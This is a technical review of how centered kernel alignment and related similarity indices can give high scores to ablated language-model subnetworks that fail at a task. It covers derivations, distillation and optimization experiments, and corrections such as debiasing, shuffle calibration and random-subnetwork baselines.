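*Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* recommends manipulating the images experimentally to remove such correlations. This is hard with natural photographs because, as Dujmović and colleagues point out, nobody knows all the correlated properties, and regressing out the known ones may not be enough. Circuit researchers usually generate their prompts from templates, so they know most of what varies and can balance it.

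Even without an obvious confound, a similarity score from one set of inputs may not hold for another. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) compared 64 image models on 23 datasets. Pairs with intermediate CKA scores varied the most from one dataset to the next. Similarity was strongly associated with differences in task performance on datasets of natural images from a single domain. The association varied widely on datasets with several domains and was consistently weak on specialized ones. Similarity may therefore track performance fairly well in a circuit study of one narrow task, but the strength of the association has to be measured for each task.

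### Identical terms in the residual stream

A subnetwork has more in common with its full model than two separately trained networks do. At any site, the full model's residual stream is the sum of the embedding, the outputs of the components that the subnetwork keeps and the outputs of those it leaves out. Mean ablation replaces the last of these with constants, which centering removes. Call the centered sum of the retained terms P and the centered sum of the lost terms Q. If the retained components give the same outputs in both runs, then

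X = P + Q and Y = P

In practice, ablation changes the input to later components, so their outputs will match only approximately. The embedding always matches exactly.

Suppose that P and Q lie in perpendicular directions of activation space. The inner product of any row of P with any row of Q is then zero, and the full model's Gram matrix is PPᵀ + QQᵀ. Suppose also that P and Q are uncorrelated across prompts. Then PᵀQ = 0, and the overlap ⟨PPᵀ, QQᵀ⟩, which equals ‖PᵀQ‖², is zero as well. Writing a for the norm of PPᵀ and b for the norm of QQᵀ, we get

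CKA = a² / (a √(a² + b²)) = a / √(a² + b²)

With a = 3b, the score is 3/√10, or about 0.95. This is the deletion formula in another form, applied to whole components instead of single directions. The score does not depend on what the lost components do. If Q contains everything that distinguishes "Mary" from "John", the subnetwork fails completely and still scores 0.95. If the ablation inserts unrelated activations of the same size instead of constants, the score is a²/(a² + b²), or 0.90.

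The score is lower if the retained and lost parts don't vary along perpendicular directions. If they are uncorrelated but vary along the same directions in the same proportions, the score is a/(a + b). When a = 3b, this is 0.75, and partial overlap gives a score between 0.75 and 0.95. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, derive a special case. If every layer adds an uncorrelated update with the same covariance, the CKA between the streams after layers i and j is i/j, for i less than j. For layers 23 and 24, this is 0.96, although the 24th layer's update is uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

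Gahtan and colleagues also measured CKA between layers in 16 language models, averaging each model's activations over the tokens in each of 10,000 passages of web text. Their scores for adjacent layers directly estimate how much a missing layer matters to CKA, because a subnetwork that kept everything earlier and mean-ablated the whole layer would have the same stream after the layer as before it. The table compares the average measured score with the average of i/(i + 1), the score expected from accumulation alone.

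| Model | Layers | From accumulation alone | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

In Pythia-1.4B, a subnetwork could lose a typical layer's MLP and all its attention heads and still score about 0.95 at that layer's output. The measured scores are higher than accumulation alone would produce, largely because real layers make correlated updates. Outlying tokens don't explain this difference. When Gahtan and colleagues scaled every token's vector to length 1 before averaging, the layers of all 16 models were still more alike overall than accumulation alone would make them.

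The effect of a missing layer on CKA could grow in later components, which receive altered input, and these averages come from ordinary text rather than prompts for a particular task. But a circuit usually omits parts of many layers rather than one entire layer, and the heads essential to a behavior may contribute only a small part of their layer's output, so a subnetwork could still score 0.95 without them.

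Comparing component outputs before they enter the residual stream removes the shared terms. *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers* (2025) made this comparison for the feed-forward layers within each of three models, noting that residual sums partly explain the high similarity of adjacent full layers. The feed-forward outputs still had clear regions of high similarity, so accumulation isn't the only source. In a circuit study, comparing each retained component's output between the full-model and ablated runs would show whether the upstream ablations had disturbed it. It wouldn't measure what the subnetwork had lost, because a mean-ablated component has a constant output, for which CKA is undefined.

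### The score of the empty subnetwork

The simplest way to measure how much similarity a subnetwork inherits is to compute CKA for the empty subnetwork, in which every head and MLP is mean-ablated. The faithfulness ratio already uses this subnetwork as its zero point. The empty subnetwork's CKA can be undefined or as high as almost 1, depending on which tokens the researcher records and how they compute the averages.

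In the prompts about Mary and John, the last token is always "to". If the prompts have the same length, its position is also the same, so its embedding is identical in every row. Centering then removes the embedding, so it contributes nothing to a similarity score computed from activations at that token. If the researcher also replaces each ablated component's output with one average used for all prompts, those outputs are constant too. The empty subnetwork's representation then doesn't vary at all, and the formula for CKA divides zero by zero.

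The result changes if the averages are computed separately for each template, as Wang and colleagues did. The empty subnetwork then has one activation vector per template, the embedding plus the average output of every component for that template. These vectors reproduce the average difference between templates almost exactly. In the two-template example, the empty subnetwork therefore scores 0.99995 despite having no working components, the same score as the subnetwork that had lost only the answer direction.

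Pooling over tokens reintroduces similarity that comes from the shared embedding. If every token position is a separate row, the rows differ because "Mary", "and" and "shop" have different embeddings, and both runs contain these differences. If the researcher instead averages over the tokens of each prompt, prompts with different words still have different averages in both runs.

In this task, the prompt contains "Mary" once and "John" twice when "Mary" is the answer, and the counts are reversed when "John" is the answer. The average embedding therefore shifts along the difference between the two names' embeddings depending on which name is correct. Because this average linearly encodes the answer before any layer has run, a probe could recover the answer from the empty subnetwork's pooled activations, even though nothing has moved it to the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

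Recording only the last token doesn't always exclude the embedding. In the copying task of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the last token is the final word of the repeated sequence, and that word changes from prompt to prompt. The study's design also creates shared activations, because each prompt is identical to the corrupted prompt that supplies its replacement activations at the first 17 of 22 positions. This kind of transformer processes text from left to right, so replacing a component's output at those positions leaves it unchanged.

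If a researcher treated every position as a row, 17 of every 22 rows would therefore match for any subnetwork, even an empty one. If all positions had the same covariance and the two runs were unrelated at the other five, CKA would be (17/22)², or about 0.60. Massive activations on the first token would push it higher. Pooling positions might account for much of a high score on this task, but matched positions alone couldn't produce the study's medians, which were 0.93 or higher in every model. Comparing the circuits' scores with an empty subnetwork's, computed with the same ablation and rows, would show how much of the similarity came from the circuits.

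### When the correction removes the computation

One could also regress the empty subnetwork's Gram matrix out of both runs, as Cui and colleagues do with the inputs. In the derivation with P and Q, if the retained terms come only from the embedding and the template averages, the regression removes the subnetwork's entire Gram matrix and leaves QQᵀ for the full model. The subnetwork's similarity of 0.95 then correctly disappears.

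A defender of uncorrected scores can point out that everything a network computes is a function of its inputs, so a flexible enough regression on them would remove all of it. The correction avoids this by subtracting only a multiple of one matrix of input similarities, but the result then depends on how the researcher measures similarity between inputs. Cui and colleagues defend this simple regression by reporting that adding higher powers of the input similarities barely improved the fit. This supports their choice of regression, but it doesn't show that the part removed was irrelevant to the task.

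This correction can delete the information that the behavior depends on. Suppose the inputs vary in two uncorrelated patterns, both with eigenvalue 1, and the full model's eigenvalues for these patterns are 4 and 1. The best-fitting multiple of the input matrix is 2.5, so the subtraction leaves 1.5 for the first pattern and −1.5 for the second. Setting negative eigenvalues to zero then deletes the second pattern. If that pattern contains the answer, the corrected score no longer depends on the behavior, even though the model represents the answer and later layers use it. A layer that passes its input on unchanged has no corrected score, although passing information on may be its role in the circuit.

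This problem particularly affects copying tasks. A working circuit copies information about the target word to the last position, so the prompts' representations there may resemble one another in the same way as their target words' embeddings do. Regressing out the similarities between those embeddings would then remove some of the similarity that the circuit itself produced.

Using the previous layer as the baseline makes the problem worse in a deep network. Cui and colleagues found that this baseline detected more trained pairs in some deep blocks, but they warn that it discards information from all earlier layers and eventually can no longer represent functional similarity. For a circuit spread over several layers, it would remove the early components' contributions and leave only the latest change.

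If the prompts are balanced so that template and answer are uncorrelated, the researcher doesn't have to separate them afterward by regression. But balancing can't remove the terms that a subnetwork shares with its full model. In the two-template example, the empty subnetwork scores 0.99995 even on perfectly balanced prompts.

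## Changing the score and the behavior independently

The high scores described so far were side effects of ablation, pruning or ordinary training, but researchers have also changed the score deliberately. CKA is differentiable, so they can use gradient methods to adjust activations or weights until the score rises or falls. If they can raise the score without producing the behavior, a high score is not sufficient evidence for a circuit claim. Nor is a low score evidence against the claim if the behavior remains after they lower the score.

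### Noise optimized to resemble brain recordings

For each of five sets of monkey recordings, Cloos and colleagues made a matrix of random noise with the same shape and adjusted its entries until its similarity to the recordings reached a fixed threshold near 1. They did this separately for each of six similarity measures. As the score rose, they trained linear classifiers to recover a property of the experiment from the synthetic data, and compared their accuracy with that of classifiers trained on the real recordings.

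In one experiment, monkeys watched colored moving dots and reported either their color or their direction, depending on a cue. The recordings came from the frontal eye field, a brain region involved in eye movements, and the classifiers had to recover which feature the monkeys had been cued to report. Data optimized for CKA reached scores near 1, but the classifiers were still less accurate on it than on the real recordings. The same happened with ordinary linear regression.

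In this experiment, the synthetic data score near the maximum despite losing task information, which is the failure that matters for circuit claims. The data don't come from a network and produce no behavior, so the experiment shows only what a later layer could have read from them. The loss is possible only because the score is below 1. At exactly 1, the synthetic data would be a rotated and rescaled copy of the recordings and would keep all their information. CKA gives low-variance directions so little weight that losing the information in them barely lowers the score.

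Cloos and colleagues also measured how high each score was when classifier accuracy on the synthetic data had covered 90% of the distance from chance to its level on the recordings. In a similar experiment with recordings from the prefrontal cortex, the six measures reached that point at scores ranging from below 0.5 to almost 1. An angular version of Procrustes similarity reached it at about 0.5 on those recordings but at more than 0.8 on recordings from the frontal eye field. A fixed cutoff such as 0.9 therefore means different things for different measures, and even for the same measure on different datasets. In some datasets the classifiers did better on the synthetic data than on the recordings, for reasons the researchers could not identify, so a high score doesn't always come with lower classifier accuracy.

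They then optimized two measures at once toward different targets to see which combinations of scores are possible. On the frontal eye field data, a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but not the reverse. CKA and a common form of RSA were mostly independent, so reporting both, as Mechanistic Validity recommends, is a stricter requirement than reporting either alone.

The optimizer is a possible confound because it fits the largest component of the recordings first. A different path to the same score might capture the task information earlier. Cloos and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully separate the optimizer's behavior from the measure's.

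### Training attention heads on CKA

*Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) changed the CKA of circuits in language models and measured the behavior directly. The teacher was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and the students had 1 and 3 billion. In the entity tracking task, the model reads where several objects are and completes a sentence such as "Box C contains the". In the theory of mind task, it reads a short story and answers a question about what a character believes.

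The researchers first identified the attention heads responsible for each task and paired student heads with teacher heads. They then trained only the student's circuit heads, using the loss

task loss + λ Σ (1 − CKA)

where the sum runs over the pairs and λ sets the weight of similarity. They also trained students on each part of the loss alone, on random pairs of heads, and on whole layers at matching depths. The table shows the accuracy of the full student model.

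| Training | Entity tracking, 1B | Entity tracking, 3B | Theory of mind, 1B | Theory of mind, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| CKA alone | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Task loss alone | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Task loss and CKA, random pairs | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Task loss and CKA, whole layers | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Task loss and CKA, matched pairs | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

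Training on CKA alone had almost no effect on entity tracking and slightly reduced accuracy on theory of mind, though with 1,000 test stories, the 0.03 drop could be partly chance. When the researchers ran the entity tracking circuit by itself, with all other heads mean-ablated, CKA training produced a small gain, from 0.65 to 0.68 in the smaller student and from 0.70 to 0.72 in the larger.

This looks like a high score without the behavior, but we can't confirm it because Wadhwa and colleagues don't report the CKA that the heads reached in this condition. The CKA probably rose, since it rose even when the task loss was competing with it. The students could also already track entities far better than chance (0.14). At most, the result shows that more similarity didn't bring more of the behavior.

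How the researchers measured CKA may explain this. They took each head's activations before its output weights, which determine what the head adds to the residual stream. The CKA loss therefore doesn't depend on the output weights of the last heads in the circuit, and no part of it rewards a correct answer. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) point out more generally that CKA is invariant to rotations, most of which would disrupt the later layers.

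### When similarity and function rise together

Adding the task loss changed the result. Wadhwa and colleagues examined the smaller entity-tracking student on prompts it had not seen in training.

| Measure | Before training | Task loss alone | Task loss and CKA, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| CKA between paired heads | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Attention to the correct object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
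| Rank correlation of causal scores | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

The attention figures cover three pairs of heads that fetch the answer. The causal scores come from path patching, which replaces what a head sends to the output with its value on a corrupted prompt and measures how much the probability of the correct answer falls. The last row shows whether the student heads with the highest causal scores are paired with the teacher heads with the highest causal scores. With 34 pairs, a correlation of 0.18 is indistinguishable from zero, but 0.55 is very unlikely to be chance.

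This is good evidence that CKA can track function. The CKA term doesn't specify where a head should attend or how much it should matter to the answer, yet adding it made the student's heads more like the teacher's in both respects. The increase in CKA was also specific to the chosen pairs, since CKA between the same student heads and other heads in the teacher's circuit stayed at 0.30 to 0.35.

However, the benefit depended on which heads were paired. With random pairs, the same loss left both students less accurate than before training. Aligning whole layers helped on entity tracking, but less than aligning matched heads. Wadhwa and colleagues chose the matched pairs by ablation, so the successful condition used causal information that CKA doesn't contain.

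Their matching rule was also rough. It paired each student head with the teacher head that had the most similar ablation effect, measuring both effects from the student's original accuracy. That baseline cancels when the effects are compared by subtraction, so the rule pairs heads by the accuracy that remains after ablation. If removing a head lowers the student's accuracy from 0.68 to 0.66, its match is a teacher head whose removal lowers the teacher's accuracy from 0.85 to about 0.66. A minor head in the student can therefore be matched with a major one in the teacher. Even so, the rule did much better than chance.

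A circuit researcher doesn't face the pairing problem, because each head in the subnetwork can be paired with the same head in the full model. In that respect, the matched condition is the fairer comparison. But that condition also needed the task loss, and choosing a subnetwork for its CKA involves nothing equivalent.

Similarity also needs to be measured on new prompts, because a gain on training data may not carry over. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) describes models trained to represent brain recordings from different people in similar ways. Training raised CKA within batches of training data, but agreement on held-out data, measured with RSA, fell from 0.153 to 0.135 as the similarity objective was given more weight. The CKA of 0.71 in the distillation experiment was measured on new prompts.

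### Keeping the behavior and changing the score

Other experiments test whether the score can change while the behavior stays the same. Davari and colleagues took an image classifier that was 85.9% accurate on CIFAR-10 and calculated the CKA between every pair of its layers. They then retrained the network to produce a different set of CKA scores, with a second loss term that kept its outputs close to the originals. Training gave more weight to the target scores when accuracy held up and less when it fell.

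| Target | Accuracy, linear CKA | Accuracy, distance-based CKA |
|---|---|---|
| High CKA between first and last layers | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| High CKA between all layers | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| Low CKA between all layers | 85.4% | 84.3% |

They even made the plotted table of scores look like a Christmas tree, a goblin or a carrot, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. In wider networks, they removed the blocks of similar layers that Nguyen and colleagues had traced to a few images, again with little change in accuracy.

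Each comparison is between layers of one working network, so none involves a subnetwork that fails. The comparisons show that one behavior is compatible with both very high and very low scores. The high scores are still informative because of how the optimizer produced them. In the last hidden layer of the network with high CKA between all layers, it had moved many images from a single class far from everything else. Davari and colleagues had not specified this solution, which resembles the shared-outlier effect described earlier.

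Csiszárik and colleagues lowered CKA in a simpler way. They added a linear layer to a trained image classifier. The layer initially passed activations through unchanged, and they trained only this layer, with a penalty on the CKA between the original and transformed activations. Accuracy stayed essentially the same while CKA fell below 0.7, which is lower than the average of 0.922 they measured where a linear layer joined separately trained networks of a similar design.

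A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that activations vary equally along two uncorrelated directions and that later layers use only one of them. Tripling the activations along the other direction multiplies its variance by nine, so

CKA = (1 × 1 + 1 × 9) / (√(1² + 1²) × √(1² + 9²)) = 10 / √164 ≈ 0.78

The output doesn't change at all. This is a low score despite the same behavior.

Experiments with two separate networks give more direct evidence about high scores. Csiszárik and colleagues fed the activations of one network into the later layers of another through a linear layer. They first fitted this layer by least squares to match the two sets of activations, then trained it on the task. In a ten-layer classifier, this training improved performance but lowered CKA with the second network's own activations. Choosing between the two versions by CKA would therefore have favored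 the worse one, although this result doesn't show that a high-scoring version can fail completely at the task.

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, lowered CKA in a language-model experiment so that the members of an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are combined, would learn different things. Each new member was trained with a penalty on its CKA with an earlier one. This worked in image classifiers, where a linear classifier trained on the ensemble's features for a new set of images reached 35.7% accuracy, compared with 29.8% for an ordinary ensemble.

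In language models, the penalty reduced CKA but did not improve prediction loss. Yunis trained small transformers on simple stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. The ordinary ensembles had a loss of 7.68, and the five versions with a CKA penalty had losses between 7.69 and 7.72. Yunis then computed CKA on the gradients of the prediction loss instead of on the activations. It was still high, so Yunis concludes that the models had satisfied the objective without really changing their predictions.

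This evidence is indirect, since CKA between gradients can be distorted in the same ways as any other CKA. Comparing the models' predictions directly would give stronger evidence. If Yunis is right, the language models are another case of a low score with the same behavior. In the image classifiers, however, lowering CKA did change what the networks learned. Yunis suggests that language modeling uses more of a network's capacity and leaves less room for different solutions.

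### Function and representation in linear networks

These experiments find particular networks in which the score and the behavior come apart. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far they can do so in a network simple enough to solve exactly. It has two layers of weights and no nonlinearity:

h = W₁x and y = W₂h

In a two-layer linear network, the input x produces the hidden representation h = W₁x and the output y = W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden representation to Qh but leaves the output the same. Unless Q only rotates and rescales the activations, this can change their Gram matrix and therefore the CKA score. With enough hidden neurons, the hidden representation can be changed almost arbitrarily without affecting the output. Researchers constructed a network that solved its task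 perfectly while its hidden representations of the inputs formed the outline of an elephant.

Changing the behavior without changing the score is simpler. Two networks with the same W₁ and different W₂ have identical hidden representations, so their CKA is exactly 1, but they can compute different functions. A subnetwork can't acquire new readout weights, but ablation can have the same effect by removing later components. Suppose we take a model that does the Mary and John task, keep everything up to the layer before the name mover heads, and mean-ablate every later head. At that layer, the subnetwork and the full model have identical activations and a CKA of 1, but the subnetwork no longer has the name mover heads.

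Braun and colleagues also identified conditions that tie representation to function. Some of the weights that solve a task minimize the total squared size of the two weight matrices, and others minimize the total squared size of the hidden activations and the readout weights. In either group, the training data determine the Gram matrix, so two networks from the same group that have learned the same task must have a CKA of 1. A lower score would show that their tasks differ.

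Even under these conditions, a CKA of 1 doesn't prove that two networks compute the same function. In the second group, the paper's formula sets the hidden Gram matrix equal to the matrix square root of the outputs' Gram matrix, so the earlier sign-reversal problem remains. A network trained to prefer "John" wherever another prefers "Mary" could have the same hidden Gram matrix.

There is some reason to expect networks to end up near these solutions. Braun and colleagues proved that only solutions in the second group minimize the expected error when random noise disturbs the weights. Neither robustness to input noise nor good performance on new data selects for them. Training that favors small weights also pushes networks toward these solutions, which may help explain why CKA worked so well when Kornblith and colleagues matched layers across training runs.

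The theory covers only linear networks, but the researchers found that they could also change the activations of a nonlinear network without changing its predictions. They made a handwritten-digit classifier's activations on 1,024 images form a picture of two elephants, while its predicted class stayed the same for every training image. They also made other changes to such networks that preserved the function exactly. Most of these changes made accuracy fall more when they added noise to the weights, as the linear theory predicts.

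Circuit claims are about subnetworks, which aren't produced by such training. The full model may be close to a solution with small weights, but ablation removes parts of it without adjusting the rest. The conditions that link representation to function in trained networks therefore don't guarantee the same link in an ablated one.

### From optimized networks to ordinary subnetworks

A defender of CKA can reply that an optimizer will exploit the weaknesses of any measure, while an ordinary circuit search isn't designed to. Davari and colleagues partly agree. They don't want to cast doubt on CKA in general, and they note that some of the changes they studied may never arise in many applications. They mainly warn about models whose training is unknown or uncontrolled.

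Circuit searches also have much less freedom than these optimizers. A method like ACDC can keep or remove a connection, but it can't stretch a direction or move one class of inputs away from the others. It also selects connections by their effect on the output, so any high CKA in the resulting circuit is a by-product. The optimized examples show that a high score can accompany missing information, but not how often this happens among subnetworks that researchers would propose.

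These examples are relevant to ordinary networks because the optimizers relied on features that such networks already have. The synthetic brain data reached high scores by matching the largest components first, and the retrained classifier reached them through a group of extreme inputs. Language models have dominant directions and massive activations even when no one optimizes for CKA, and a subnetwork can inherit both from the full model.

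One comparison of ordinarily trained models also found high CKA despite large internal differences. *What Survives Distillation?* reports a CKA of 0.9998 between the early layers of GPT-2 and its smaller imitator, DistilGPT-2. It also used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a large set of features with only a few active at once, and found that only 34% of the first layer's features survived in the smaller model. Massive activations may have inflated the CKA, and sparse autoencoders can give different features even for similar activations. The mismatch arose without anyone optimizing for it, but DistilGPT-2 predicts text reasonably well, so this isn't an example of a failing network with a high score.

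The optimized cases apply most directly when researchers use CKA to choose the subnetwork. They might train a mask to maximize CKA with the full model, or try a thousand sets of heads and keep the one with the highest score. Either procedure favors subnetworks that reproduce whatever dominates the Gram matrix, whether or not they produce the behavior. The selected subnetwork's score then reflects the selection process as well as the circuit, so the researchers need a measure of behavior that was not used in the search.

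## Whether corrected scores and other indices do better

Researchers have proposed several corrections to CKA, as well as dozens of other indices. The two-template example, in which the template direction has variance 100 and the answer direction has variance 1, is a convenient test for them because we already know which subnetwork does the task. The subnetwork that loses the answer direction fails at the task but has a CKA of 0.99995, while the one that loses the template direction does the task perfectly but has a CKA of 0.01.

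### Small samples and wide layers

CKA can be high by chance when a site has more neurons than the researcher has prompts. This happens because each diagonal entry of a Gram matrix is a prompt's inner product with itself. That inner product is a sum of squares, so the diagonal entries are positive in both networks' matrices whatever the networks compute.

Suppose that the activations in both runs are independent random noise, with variance 1 in each of P neurons, on n prompts. Each diagonal entry is then about P, while the other entries average zero and have a typical size of √P. In the overlap between the two tables, the diagonals contribute nP² and the other products cancel on average. The squared size of each table is about nP² + n²P, so

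CKA ≈ nP² / (nP² + n²P) = P / (P + n)

GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 neurons. At that width, two unrelated sets of activations would score about 0.88 on 100 prompts, 0.43 on 1,000 and 0.07 on 10,000.

Real activations have less of this bias because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. The participation ratio D, the effective number of dimensions, replaces P in the formula. With ten effective dimensions and 100 prompts, the chance score is 0.09. But removing outliers or standardizing the neurons raises D, so these remedies can bring the bias back. With 100 effective dimensions, the chance score on the same prompts is 0.5.

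Debiased CKA removes the diagonal. It starts from the uncentered Gram matrix, sets the diagonal to zero, and replaces ordinary centering with a version that allows for the missing entries. For i ≠ j,

K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − (sum of row i) / (n − 2) − (sum of column j) / (n − 2) + (sum of all entries) / ((n − 1)(n − 2))

The diagonal of K̃ stays at zero. The score is again the cosine between the two tables, but it now ranges from −1 to 1 and is close to zero for unrelated activations.

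Murphy and colleagues compared a 1,024-by-1,024 random matrix with other random matrices with 10 to 250,000 columns. An approximation they quote for standard CKA gives 0.07 at 10 columns, 0.50 at 1,024 and 0.71 at 250,000. Debiased CKA correctly stayed near zero throughout.

They also compared two image classifiers with brain scans of people looking at 720 pictures. Standard CKA was only slightly higher with the correct pairing of pictures and scans than with shuffled scans. Debiased CKA was zero with shuffled scans and slightly positive for some brain regions with the correct pairing. Only the debiased version reproduced the known match between early visual areas and early network layers.

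Murphy and colleagues suggest that standard CKA partly reflects a general structure found in all brain data. The chance formula offers a simpler explanation, because shuffling the rows of a matrix doesn't change its participation ratio and so doesn't change its chance score.

Debiasing is easy, and there is no good reason to skip it in a circuit study with few prompts. But it corrects only for chance. In the two-template example with 100 prompts, the subnetwork that lost the answer still scores 0.99995 after debiasing.

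### Calibration against shuffled inputs

Debiased CKA depends on a formula derived for that one index. A more general approach is to measure the chance score directly, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, do for any index. They compute the score, shuffle the rows of one representation so that they no longer correspond to the same inputs, and compute it again. After 200 shuffles they take a threshold τ, close to the 95th percentile of all the scores, and rescale:

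calibrated score = max(0, (score − τ) / (1 − τ))

A score at the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score remains 1. If τ is 0.89, a raw score of 0.95 becomes 0.55.

The procedure can also correct for selecting the highest score. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report only the highest score, which rises with the number of comparisons even when the networks are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply the same shuffle to all layers, record the highest score after each shuffle, and derive τ from these highest scores. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same procedure.

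Both papers concern the claim that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, develop increasingly similar representations as they become more capable. Gröger and colleagues examined 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. For an index based on nearest neighbors, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the overall geometry, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

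Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute the negative half of that conclusion. The chance level of a maximum over layers grows with the representations' effective dimension, so calibration can remove a real trend along with a spurious one. For one family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict the drop from properties of each model taken separately. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its sign. A circuit researcher can avoid this problem by choosing the site before looking at the scores.

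Even a correctly calibrated score tests whether two representations are related, which is rarely in doubt in a circuit study. The shuffled scores show how similar the representations would be if they were unrelated, but a subnetwork and its full model are certain to be related because they process the same prompts with mostly the same weights. In the two-template example with 100 prompts, shuffling breaks the match between templates, and τ is about 0.04. The subnetwork that lost the answer still has a calibrated score of 0.99995, as does the empty subnetwork if the researcher computes its averages separately for each template.

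A restricted shuffle does better. Gröger and colleagues point out that when inputs come in groups, the shuffles have to preserve the grouping. For a circuit study, this suggests exchanging prompts only within each template. The subnetwork that lost the answer gives identical activations for all prompts in a template, so its score stays at 0.99995 under every shuffle, and its calibrated score is 0. A subnetwork that kept both directions would score 1 against a threshold of about 0.9999, so its calibrated score would be 1.

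This works because the researcher knew that the templates created irrelevant similarity. Other shared properties, such as the object that changes hands in the sentence, would still inflate the score unless the shuffle preserved them too.

### Random subnetworks as a baseline

Other subnetworks of the same model provide a better baseline for a circuit. A circuit might score high only because almost any subnetwork of its size would. A researcher can test this by drawing subnetworks of that size at random and computing their CKA with the full model on the same prompts, at the same site and with the same ablation. Random subnetworks share the embedding, the template averages and any components the study never ablates with the circuit, so they reproduce the sources of inherited similarity without anyone having to list them.

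The subnetworks need to match the circuit in size because a larger subnetwork keeps more of the terms in the residual stream, which tends to raise its score even if none of the additional components contribute to the behavior.

Gröger and colleagues' formula can use the random subnetworks in place of the shuffles. Suppose a circuit has a CKA of 0.98. If the 95th percentile of the random subnetworks' scores is 0.40, the calibrated score is 0.97, and the raw score reflects something unusual about the circuit. If the 95th percentile is 0.97, the calibrated score is 0.33, and most of the similarity comes from being a subnetwork of that model. With 100 random subnetworks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

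Matching only the number of connections can make the baseline too easy to beat. Connections chosen at random from a large network often fail to form a path from input to output, so many of these subnetworks behave almost like the empty one. Matching the number of components in each layer gives a stricter comparison. Replacing one group of the circuit's heads, such as the name movers, with other heads from the same layers is stricter still. The researcher should also confirm that the baseline subnetworks fail at the task, since some might implement the behavior by chance.

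A circuit that beats the baseline preserves more of the full model's dominant structure than a typical subnetwork does, but that structure could be irrelevant to the behavior. In the two-template example, a subnetwork containing the components that write the template direction would outscore most other subnetworks without representing the answer.

### RSA and centering

If no correction to CKA solves the problem, another index might. RSA is the most common alternative, but one popular version of it is almost the same index. This version compares the squared Euclidean distances between inputs, where CKA compares inner products. The two are linked by

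squared distance between i and j = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

Kᵢᵢ is constant across row i and Kⱼⱼ is constant down column j, so centering the rows and columns of the table of squared distances removes both. This leaves the centered Gram matrix multiplied by −2, a factor that cancels in the cosine between two tables. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) states that RSA on squared distances, with centering, equals linear CKA.

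Without centering, RSA can be high for unrelated representations. For example, two single-neuron representations of three inputs might have activations (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2). These activations are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0. The squared distances between the three pairs of inputs are 4, 1 and 1 in the first representation and 0, 9 and 9 in the second, and the cosine between these lists is 1/3. Because distances are never negative, the cosine between any two such lists is above 0.

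Mechanistic Validity advises reporting RSA alongside CKA. This adds nothing if the researcher computes RSA with centered squared distances, but versions of RSA based on rank correlations can give different scores from CKA.

Comparing the network's table with one built from the task's labels is more informative, but variance still distorts the score. In the two-template example, the full model does the task perfectly, yet its centered cosine with the table for the correct answer is only 1/√(100² + 1), or about 0.01. A subnetwork without the answer scores 0. The full model correctly ranks higher, but noise in a real experiment could easily hide a difference of 0.01.

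Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, found this weakness in simulations. They built similarity tables from several known properties, added noise and tested for each property separately. RSA often missed properties that contributed little variance. They could detect these properties at much higher noise levels when they first split the table into dimensions and tested each property against its best-matching dimension.

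### CCA, Procrustes and the weight of each direction

CCA averages the correlations between matched directions, weighting each direction equally. The subnetwork that lost the answer has a correlation of 1 for the template and nothing to match the answer, so CCA halves its score to 0.5 for a loss that did not show up in CKA.

Equal weighting causes other problems. If ablation shrinks the answer direction to 1% of its normal size instead of deleting it, the correlation and the CCA score are both still 1, but later layers receive a much weaker signal than the one they were trained on. CCA also fails when neurons outnumber prompts, because each representation can then usually produce any pattern across the prompts, which makes every correlation 1. For GPT-2 small, this happens with fewer than about 770 prompts.

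*Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such measures by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), describes two variants meant to reduce the influence of noise. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first discards the smallest principal components, usually keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance. In the two-template example, the template direction alone has 100/101 of the variance, or 99.01%, so SVCCA discards the answer from the full model before comparing the two networks. The subnetwork that lost the answer then gets a perfect score of 1.

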